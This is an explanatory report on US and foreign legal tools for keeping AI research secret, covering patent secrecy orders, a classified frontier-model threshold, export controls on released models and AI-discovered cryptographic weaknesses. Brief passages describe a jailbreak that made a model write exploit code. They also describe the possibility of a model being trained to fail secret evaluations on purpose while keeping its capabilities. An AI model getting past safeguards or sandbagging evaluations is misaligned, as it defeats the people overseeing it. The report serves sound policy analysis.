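Suppose an AI company applies for a patent on a way to train models to find software vulnerabilities. The government has no property interest in the invention, so the patent office refers the application to the defence agencies most likely to want it kept secret. If the head of one of these agencies believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the patent office must issue a secrecy order. While the order is in force, the company receives no patent and may not publish or disclose the invention without permission.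 The agency can renew the order every year. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the right to a patent and faces up to two years in prison.

The standard for imposing a patent secrecy order is easier for agencies to meet than the one in the executive order, which requires officials to be able to identify or describe the expected damage. The House Committee on Government Operations called the patent standard "subjective and absolute" and found that, as of 1980, no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. The number of orders in force rose from 3,435 in mid-1951 to 6,149 at the end of 1958, then ranged between 4,100 and 5,100 for the next two decades. The orders affected academic cryptographers as well as weapons designers. Many covered inventions by the government or its contractors. The military's patent board called outside inventors "John Does", and the committee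 thought the system was heavily weighted against them.

Inventors have a right to compensation, but few had obtained any by the time of the report. The Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand secrecy orders the board requested. Ten of the claims were denied. The department held that an inventor suffered no loss if the government was the only possible customer and did not use the invention. An AI company could answer that a training method has an obvious commercial market, but it would still have to prove how much money its method would have made, which is hard when nobody else may see the method.

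Agencies care about patent applications even when the product is on sale, because an application can reveal how to make it. In an example from the report, the Navy developed a paint during the Second World War that kept ships' hulls clean for up to 18 months. Its patent lawyer later testified that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to work out how to make it within a reasonable time, whereas the application was "a book which tells the complete story". Similarly, millions of people can use an AI model without learning how its developer trained it, but a good patent application would explain the method.

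The company can avoid all this by not applying for a patent. It can keep the method as a trade secret, as AI developers often do, or publish it before anyone in government sees it. The Act therefore works best on inventions whose owners want patents, and gives officials little help with an algorithmic insight that a researcher is about to post online.

### Would a court allow the government to classify AI research?

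Congress could create an AI equivalent of Restricted Data. Such a law would forbid private researchers from publishing their own discoveries, so the main obstacle would be the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American courts rarely permit prior restraints (orders that forbid publication in advance).

The nearest precedent is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from public material and interviews with scientists and officials. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that even if the individual facts were public, Morland had combined them in a way nobody had disclosed before.

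Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, which stopped publication while the case continued. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought Morland's article was different because it concerned a technical subject rather than past events, and because the government had a specific statute on its side. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

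The government dropped the suit after others published essentially the same information in September 1979, and the magazine printed the article. No higher court decided whether Warren was right, so his decision does not bind other courts. According to Quist, this remains the only case in which the government has sued a private party that refused to comply over Restricted Data.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this history to a future law on AI research. They expect the First Amendment to protect academic work and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Forbidding publication of such work would be what they call a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. If the law aimed to prevent the development of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues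 goals its developers did not intend, the government would have to persuade a judge that publishing a particular paper brought that danger close enough to meet this standard.

The answer may also depend on what the government wants to suppress. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, a 1990s case, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. Federal courts in California treated the program's human-readable source code as a form of expression but were less willing to protect object code, the version a machine runs. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not model weights, which nobody reads to learn another person's ideas.

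If they are right, the government would have its weakest legal case for classifying algorithmic insights, which are also the hardest information for it to control in practice. To contain such an insight, officials would have to restrict the kind of expression that courts protect most strongly.

Mark and Scher nevertheless see the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress defined a sensitive field and gave an agency authority over information about it, including information from outside government, as a useful administrative precedent. They argue that an AI scheme would also need a new statute, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of major economic and political importance. The nuclear system shows how Congress could arrange the powers, appeals and reviews. It is much weaker evidence that the arrangement would survive a constitutional challenge, because the one case that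 might have tested it ended early.

A government lawyer could make a serious argument for a narrow version of such a law. Nobody can recall a paper after publication, so a judge who waits until the harm is under way will be too late to prevent it. Warren accepted this reasoning even though Morland's readers would have needed plutonium, factories and years of work to use what he wrote. Some AI findings, such as a working method for breaking into hospital networks, could do harm much faster, perhaps on the day they are published.

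The publisher's lawyer could reply that this reasoning has no obvious limit when applied to AI. Hydrogen bomb designs have very few peaceful uses, whereas a better way to train neural networks has many. Almost any good paper in the field helps someone build something dangerous a little sooner. The end of the *Progressive* case also suggests that an injunction may delay the spread of information by only a few months if other people can work out the same thing. These objections seem decisive against classifying general research on training methods, at least while the danger depends on many later steps by other people. They are much weaker against keeping secret a specific finding that is ready to use as a weapon.

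The government could also punish an author after publication, but a trial may force it to confirm or reveal more secrets. According to Mark and Scher, this is one reason officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline. An agreement made in advance is safer for the government. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former Central Intelligence Agency officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. Researchers who accept clearances make similar promises, so the government has a much stronger legal position with a laboratory that has agreed to work with it than with one that has not.

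### China and Britain

Chinese law gives the state more power than American law does to classify private firms' research. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, includes science and technology among the subjects that can contain state secrets. It defines a secret by its connection to national security and interests, whether or not the state owns or commissioned the information. Companies and citizens, like government bodies, must protect state secrets. A new algorithm is not automatically secret, because an authorized body must still designate it through a legal procedure. But unlike its American competitors, a private laboratory in Beijing could not object that the state neither owns nor commissioned the work, and it has no realistic prospect of overturning a secrecy decision on free-speech grounds.

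Britain's rules are closer to those of the United States. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly binds ministers, civil servants, members of the armed forces and government contractors, though it can also apply to people who receive leaked official information. It provides no general power to classify a company's independent research. The National Security Act 2023 added an offence of obtaining or disclosing trade secrets without authorisation for the benefit of a foreign power. An engineer who sells a British laboratory's model weights to a foreign intelligence service could therefore commit a national security offence even if the government has never classified the weights. The offence does not stop the laboratory from publishing its own work. However, the Patents Act 1977 allows the patent office, like its American counterpart, to prohibit publication of a patent application that might harm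 national security.

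## The classified threshold for frontier models

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Donald Trump told officials to build a classified test of how well AI models can break into computer systems, and to set a classified threshold on it. He relied on the government's power to classify tests that its own staff run. A model that scores above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can then let the government examine it before almost anyone else sees it.

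The order came after Anthropic built Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Anthropic held back the public release and gave 150 key players in cyber defence a preview so they could repair the flaws first. In May, Trump refused to sign an earlier draft of the order hours before the planned signing ceremony. That draft gave the government 90 days with each model. The final version gives it up to 30 days, which Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

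### Section 3, step by step

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" and decide how capable a model must be to count as covered. The process is a standard set of tasks for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding flaws in software. It tests only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

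The company can ask the government during development whether its model is covered. The NSA's director decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but doesn't need their agreement. The order says that the director makes "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold or judging a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that one official writes the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

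Officials then share their assessment with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order has no rule for when sharing is appropriate, so the company might receive a detailed report, a yes or no, or nothing. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that a developer "can decline the program" but cannot decline the label. He is right, although the label carries no duties under the order.

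If the company chooses to take part, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The company and the government choose them together. The public may wait longer than 30 days, since that period ends when these partners get the model. The order calls for rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property during the government's access, but leaves the details to the framework.

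Under section 3(c), nothing in the section may be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that this clause rules out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, while the benchmark provides the framework that a mandatory system would need. But the clause only stops officials from using section 3 to justify licensing. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

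### What is classified and what is merely unpublished

The order makes the test and the threshold secret, but the company still owns its weights, training methods and research. Its engineers can publish the results of their own hacking tests, even if the NSA has reached the same conclusion in a classified report.

If the NSA shares that report, only staff with clearances can read it. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the people who built a model might therefore never learn how it scored. An engineer without a clearance could be asked to fix a weakness that nobody is allowed to describe to them.

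The White House has declined to publish the voluntary framework, which sets the terms on which companies hand over their models, although the order does not describe the framework as classified. Officials could release it now, with any classified details removed, without revealing any test questions.

### The directive that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

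At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, which quotes the letter's reference to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic complained about this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

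Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side of the dispute. It reports that Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and that all of them produced the same demonstration of the exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the letter's lack of detail leaves outsiders little evidence to test it against. The company nevertheless trained a new automated filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests from programmers.

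On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after they began. Fable 5 returned the next day.

There is no sign that the classified threshold played a part in this. Officials still had more than a month to finish the threshold, and the Commerce Department acted under export rules. The episode is therefore little evidence of how good the NSA's test is, but it shows developers that the government can stop a release without using the test.

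### How an export control differs from classification

An export control requires a licence before someone sends a controlled item abroad. It can also apply inside the country, because the rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as a "deemed export". The letter ending the Fable 5 controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, covered deemed exports as well as ordinary ones. Because the controls applied to deemed exports, Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access even when working in America.

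| | Classification under the 2009 order | The export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government needs first | Ownership or control of the information, or a part in producing it | No ownership of the models |
| Who loses access | Anyone without a clearance and a work reason to see the information, including Americans | Foreign nationals, wherever they are |
| What the company can discuss | Nothing classified, except with authorised people | The models, the jailbreak and its own tests |
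| How the restriction ends | A set date or event, or an official's decision to declassify | A letter from the Commerce Department |

Anthropic's public statements show how the directive differed from classification. On the day of the directive, the company described the kind of request behind the jailbreak and argued that the result was trivial. If an official had properly classified the finding, staff who knew about it through their clearances could not have said this. American researchers also remained free to discuss the models, although in practice they could no longer use them.

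That last effect depended on how Anthropic identified its customers, since a company that already checked nationality could have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. The control also affected users within the government, which officials presumably did not want. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* relays a report that the NSA, whose analysts had been testing Mythos, lost access to it during the dispute.

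Export control works best as a substitute for classification when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off. It would have done little if Anthropic had already published Fable 5's weights. It also protects algorithmic insights poorly, since removing access to Fable 5 did not erase what its engineers had learned while building it.

### GPT-5.6 and the August decision

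OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline, but the White House asked it to wait. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during a preview, according to another outlet's report that Hashim cites. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office reportedly made the decision. OpenAI began the preview with a small group of partners on 26 June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Both dates appear in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

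Nobody has pointed to a legal order requiring OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress argues that none was necessary, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and that "voluntary" review had become licensing in practice. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with the government or shared some of its worries. Hashim also calls the result a licensing regime but thinks the government was right to act, even without proper standards. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, was more critical of the standards. PYMNTS quotes him describing an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved.

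De Mooy notes that in the case of GPT-5.6, outsiders could not tell when the order's period of up to 30 days began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. Roughly 100 organisations had been approved for access by early August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House then refused to say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, and they agreed to it.

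Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly want models that are nearly ready for launch, and will hold them in high-security environments with detailed access logs. The developer's own employees may have only limited access during the review, which would be a constraint because companies often use unreleased models internally.

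Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, appear to be outside the framework. This makes some sense because developers can't easily recall a released model and foreign developers have little reason to take part. But the exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that Nolan says worry Washington most. American open-weight developers don't know whether they can submit a model.

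The NSA wants to see more AI models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported on 27 August that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. A few days later, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News, but he didn't say what the reviewers had found.

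### Is the secrecy justified?

The NSA has good reason to keep the test questions secret. If it published them, a developer could include them in training, and a high score would show only that the model had memorized the answers. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could also train its model to fail those questions while keeping its hacking skills. The incentive to cheat this way is fairly weak while the label brings no legal duties, but it would grow if Congress made review mandatory.

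Publishing the questions could also reveal what the government knows. Hickok, who opposes most of the arrangement, accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. If some questions use real, unpatched flaws, publishing them would also show attackers what to exploit.

A column in Semafor defends secrecy on different grounds. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the practical purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. Governments usually keep that kind of knowledge about cyber attack and defence to themselves. The column also suggests that critics shouldn't assume the White House is hiding something, because there may not be much to hide yet. That is a fair warning, but it weakens the case for withholding the framework, since publishing the document would do little harm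 if it contains little of substance.

The objections mainly concern matters other than the questions themselves, such as the threshold. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether to set aside a month for review, and may find out only when customers are waiting. The large companies at the August meeting could ask about it, but smaller ones had no such chance. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours established firms. Nolan found a related fear among open-source developers that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

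Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. But early access is valuable, and without published criteria for choosing trusted partners, a rejected organisation couldn't show that officials had treated it unfairly.

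The public is even less able to judge the test, because it can't know whether the threshold is so high that it misses dangerous models or so low that the NSA spends its time on ordinary ones. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also raises a security problem, since the government may gather sensitive details about many companies' models in its own systems, where attackers could look for them.

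Part of this problem could be fixed without publishing anything secret. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models against the classified standards. Staff at these centres already work in secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners. Independent assessors would add time to a short review, and they may be slow to criticise the NSA because they depend on government money, but they could catch a badly designed test, which the public can't do.

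### Public thresholds with secret tests

De Mooy wants the government to publish the threshold for AI and keep the test secret, as its export rules do for other sensitive technology. One of her examples is encryption, where the published threshold was a key length that companies could check their products against.

Key length works unusually well as a government limit on encryption. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values. The designer chooses the length before selling the product, and anyone with the specification can check it. The only way to get under the limit is to use a shorter key, which makes the encryption easier to break, as the government wants. Key length isn't a complete measure of security, though, because a badly designed system can be weak even with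 long keys.

The closest equivalent for AI is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. De Mooy notes that earlier federal policy and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union uses 10²⁵. Like key length, compute is a number the developer can estimate before training begins.

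Training compute is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Suppose better training methods halve the compute needed for a given level of hacking skill every year. A model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would need only 5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, putting it well under the American threshold even though it would be just as dangerous. De Mooy points out that developers can also plan training to stay below a limit, or add abilities afterwards through fine-tuning, which uses comparatively little compute.

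Training compute also doesn't account for a release's safeguards or who gets access, which partly determine how dangerous the release is. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model and therefore the same training compute, but one had strong safeguards and the other went only to vetted defenders.

A threshold could instead describe what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. This would track the danger more directly but be harder to measure. Test results depend on the testers' skill, the tools they give the model and how long they let it run. Public tests also become less useful as more models approach full marks. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before the end of training whether their model will be covered. A capability threshold can't guarantee this, because developers can't test the finished model until training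 ends.

Safeguards are no easier to score. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The Fable 5 jailbreak would score low on added capability if Anthropic's tests are right. The government evidently disagreed, but there was no shared scale it could use to explain why.

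Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies publish AI hazard levels within six months, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Those systems rely more on categories described in words than on a single number, which is probably more realistic for AI.

AI therefore has no equivalent of key length, but De Mooy's proposal could work without one because she treats compute as a first screen for deciding which models to examine more closely. The government could publish a compute figure and a plain description of the capabilities it worries about, then use its secret test to decide the close cases. A small company well below the figure would know it could probably ignore the process, and a large one would know to plan for a review. Neither could tell from the published material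 how to pass the test. The exact passing mark could stay secret too, since it might reveal what level of attack the government expects its networks to survive.

De Mooy also wants the government to choose from a fixed set of outcomes, give written reasons, allow appeals and let the release go ahead if the time for review runs out. She wants it to publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were. RUSI notes that the EU's AI law already states publicly when its AI Office can demand information or evaluate a model, whereas the American threshold for access is classified. Neither De Mooy's proposals nor the EU's approach requires publishing test questions.

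### Where matters stood in December 2026

By early December the administration had published several other documents about AI safety, but no known criteria for a covered frontier model. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord sets no technical standards and isn't legally binding. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, found it very similar to the voluntary pledges Joe Biden obtained in 2023, apart from a new commitment to place outside experts inside the companies.

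The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* observes that the accord doesn't explain when the government may intervene, on what grounds or with which powers. For developers worried by the Fable 5 directive, this is the most important omission. Even if an auditor approved all of a company's controls, the company still wouldn't know whether the Commerce Department was about to send it a letter.

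On 16 October the NSA, NIST and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, take harmful actions nobody told them to take. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the guidance, which includes detailed advice on restricting what agents can reach and shutting them down, and a definition of a near miss. The NSA can evidently write for the public about dangerous models, so it is harder to believe that it couldn't describe in general terms what its threshold covers.

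The White House also created a Super Intelligence Force, which was due to meet for the first time in the last week of October. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the force is to consider how existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. Unlike liability, which applies after harm occurs, the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models before release.

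On 3 December, officials met the accord's signatories to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), does not mention the classified threshold.

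Several bills would put parts of this system into law. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight into a civilian-led framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, says the work belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combines transparency rules with independent audits and security testing, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The Center for American Progress points to an AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt at rules for restricting models.

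Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs are promising to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. Those committees could subpoena the framework without a new law and read any classified parts in private.

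## Discoveries made by AI systems: the case of cryptography

An AI model that is sold publicly can produce a result that is too dangerous to publish. The classified threshold doesn't help with such a result, because it measures a model's hacking ability, not its discoveries. In late 2026, AI companies had to decide what to do with discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics of scrambling and authenticating information.

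Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography. Anyone can use a published key to scramble a message or check a signature, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble the message or sign. RSA is secure as long as nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve schemes rely on the difficulty of a different problem, computing discrete logarithms. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so in 2024 NIST published replacements called post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

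### The lattice papers of 30 November

In July, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. But CyberScoop reported that Anthropic expected models to find flaws in deployed systems eventually, and had not settled how researchers, companies and governments should respond.

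On 30 November Anthropic published four theoretical papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA asymptotically faster than earlier methods, which means it is faster once the keys are large enough. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power of 100√*n*. The new attack is faster only when *n* is above 10,000. At *n* = 100 it needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, while the old one needs 2¹⁰⁰.

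The real attack is also useless at the key sizes people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers from universities including MIT and Stanford, estimated that it would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless said it had become less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. The other three papers made Anthropic more confident in unstructured lattices, which lack those patterns.

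Anthropic had sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government, and the secrecy before publication also caused problems. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger deployed systems. Two days later an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's website, and people began to guess that AI had broken the encryption protecting banks. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had a draft, tried to calm cryptocurrency holders. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes him asking afterwards why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left the reassurance to "random folks like me".

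Publication largely settled the matter because other specialists could read the proofs and judge how far the attack was from working. Outsiders have not been able to do the same for the discoveries that the NSA announced two days later.

### The warning of 2 December

In its announcement of 2 December, the NSA named neither the companies that had reported discoveries nor the encryption systems at risk. It called the discoveries a significant threat, alongside quantum computing, and told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. In a separate joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. Both statements can be true, since a weakness that attackers cannot yet exploit may still be serious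 for systems that will take ten years to replace. But neither included enough detail to tell whether this explained their difference in tone.

The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a statement supporting the government's guidance. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, added in a post quoted by WPXI that his company had been "briefed on something", that it was "a big deal", and that "we can't give you all the details yet".

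A US official said the NSA was not reacting to the lattice papers but declined to name the companies involved, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Many readers had assumed that the agency was responding to those papers.

On 3 December the New York Times reported that, weeks earlier, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The report relied on unnamed sources, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by the next day (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

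OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had discovered the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses lie in "the underlying mathematics" and have always existed, so a vendor can't remove them by fixing a bug. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not mention a request to pause, and they defended testing models on cryptography as a way to give defenders time.

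### What nobody outside can yet tell

The public still doesn't know which systems the discoveries affect. The companies say the new standards "rely on different math principles", which suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key schemes such as RSA or elliptic curves. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that on 2 December the investor Nic Carter suggested two explanations. Either a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms, or the NSA was worried about lattices. The companies have since ruled out lattices, but that doesn't prove Carter's other explanation. The weaknesses might make an attack easier only for someone with a quantum computer, or affect a scheme that few people use.

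The NSA's guidance offers hints but doesn't settle the question. It tells operators to find and remove several methods that the government never approved for national security systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) explains that the guidance does not say anyone has broken or weakened those methods. The guidance also suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap where operators can't upgrade yet. The agency would hardly recommend this if it thought large RSA keys were about to fail, though it may have written the advice partly to avoid revealing what it knows. According to Faisal's summary of the New York Times report, nobody had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

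OpenAI and Anthropic separately found cryptographic weaknesses, but they have not said whether they found the same one. It is also unclear whether other companies reported discoveries.

There is no public evidence of a formal decision to classify the findings. The companies speak of consulting the government about disclosure, which is compatible with a voluntary agreement. Prince's "can't" could refer to a classified briefing, a confidentiality agreement or a promise to a business partner, and his "yet" suggests he expects to say more later. The NSA's own analysis may well be classified, but the companies' findings do not become government information just because they were reported.

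The arrangement in the New York Times report could change this. If the NSA began to direct or pay for the small team's research, the agency's lawyers could argue that the team was producing later results for the government. The company might then be unable to publish its next discovery.

### The dispute over academic cryptography

The NSA had a similar disagreement with universities half a century earlier. Governments did most of the serious work on ciphers until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented RSA the following year. Their work gave businesses and private citizens a way to protect messages, but it could also give foreign governments better ciphers, which would make the NSA's eavesdropping harder.

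In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in a letter that presenting or publishing papers on cryptography without a licence could break the rules on arms exports. Meyer wrote as a private member, and the agency denied that it had asked him to write, but universities took the letter seriously. At a symposium that October, Hellman presented two students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a tenured professor more easily than a student. Rivest and his colleagues delayed sending copies of their paper to thousands of *Scientific American* readers until lawyers had reviewed it.

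The government then turned to patent secrecy orders. In 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device. Under the order, Davida could have gone to prison for discussing his research with colleagues. The government imposed another that year on Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had invented a voice scrambler for ordinary radio users. Both orders drew protests, and the government withdrew them within months.

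Inventors who applied for patents risked "Government confiscation of their ideas", as the House Committee on Government Operations put it in 1980. But most academics wanted to publish papers rather than obtain patents, so secrecy orders on patent applications gave the NSA little control over the work it worried about most.

In a public speech in January 1979, Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's director, said he feared that the government had too little power over private cryptography, rather than too much, as others feared. He wanted to discuss the issue with the universities, and the agency also considered asking Congress to make review compulsory.

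### How voluntary review worked

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members included Hellman, Davida, other academics whom scientific societies had nominated, and the NSA's general counsel. The group decided against compulsory review and in February 1981 recommended a voluntary system for a trial period:

1. The NSA would tell researchers which subjects concerned it and invite them to send in manuscripts before publication.
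2. It would reply quickly, name any passages it wanted the author to change or remove, and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed.
3. An author who disagreed could take the matter to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names that the Council supplied.
4. The committee could only advise. The author would still decide whether to publish.

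Davida dissented because he thought that restraints would damage research and that the agency had not shown enough harm to justify them. The agency could not support its reply with the best evidence of harm, a list of the foreign ciphers it could read, because it could never show that list to a professor. The committee partly solved this problem, since members with clearances might see such evidence on everyone else's behalf.

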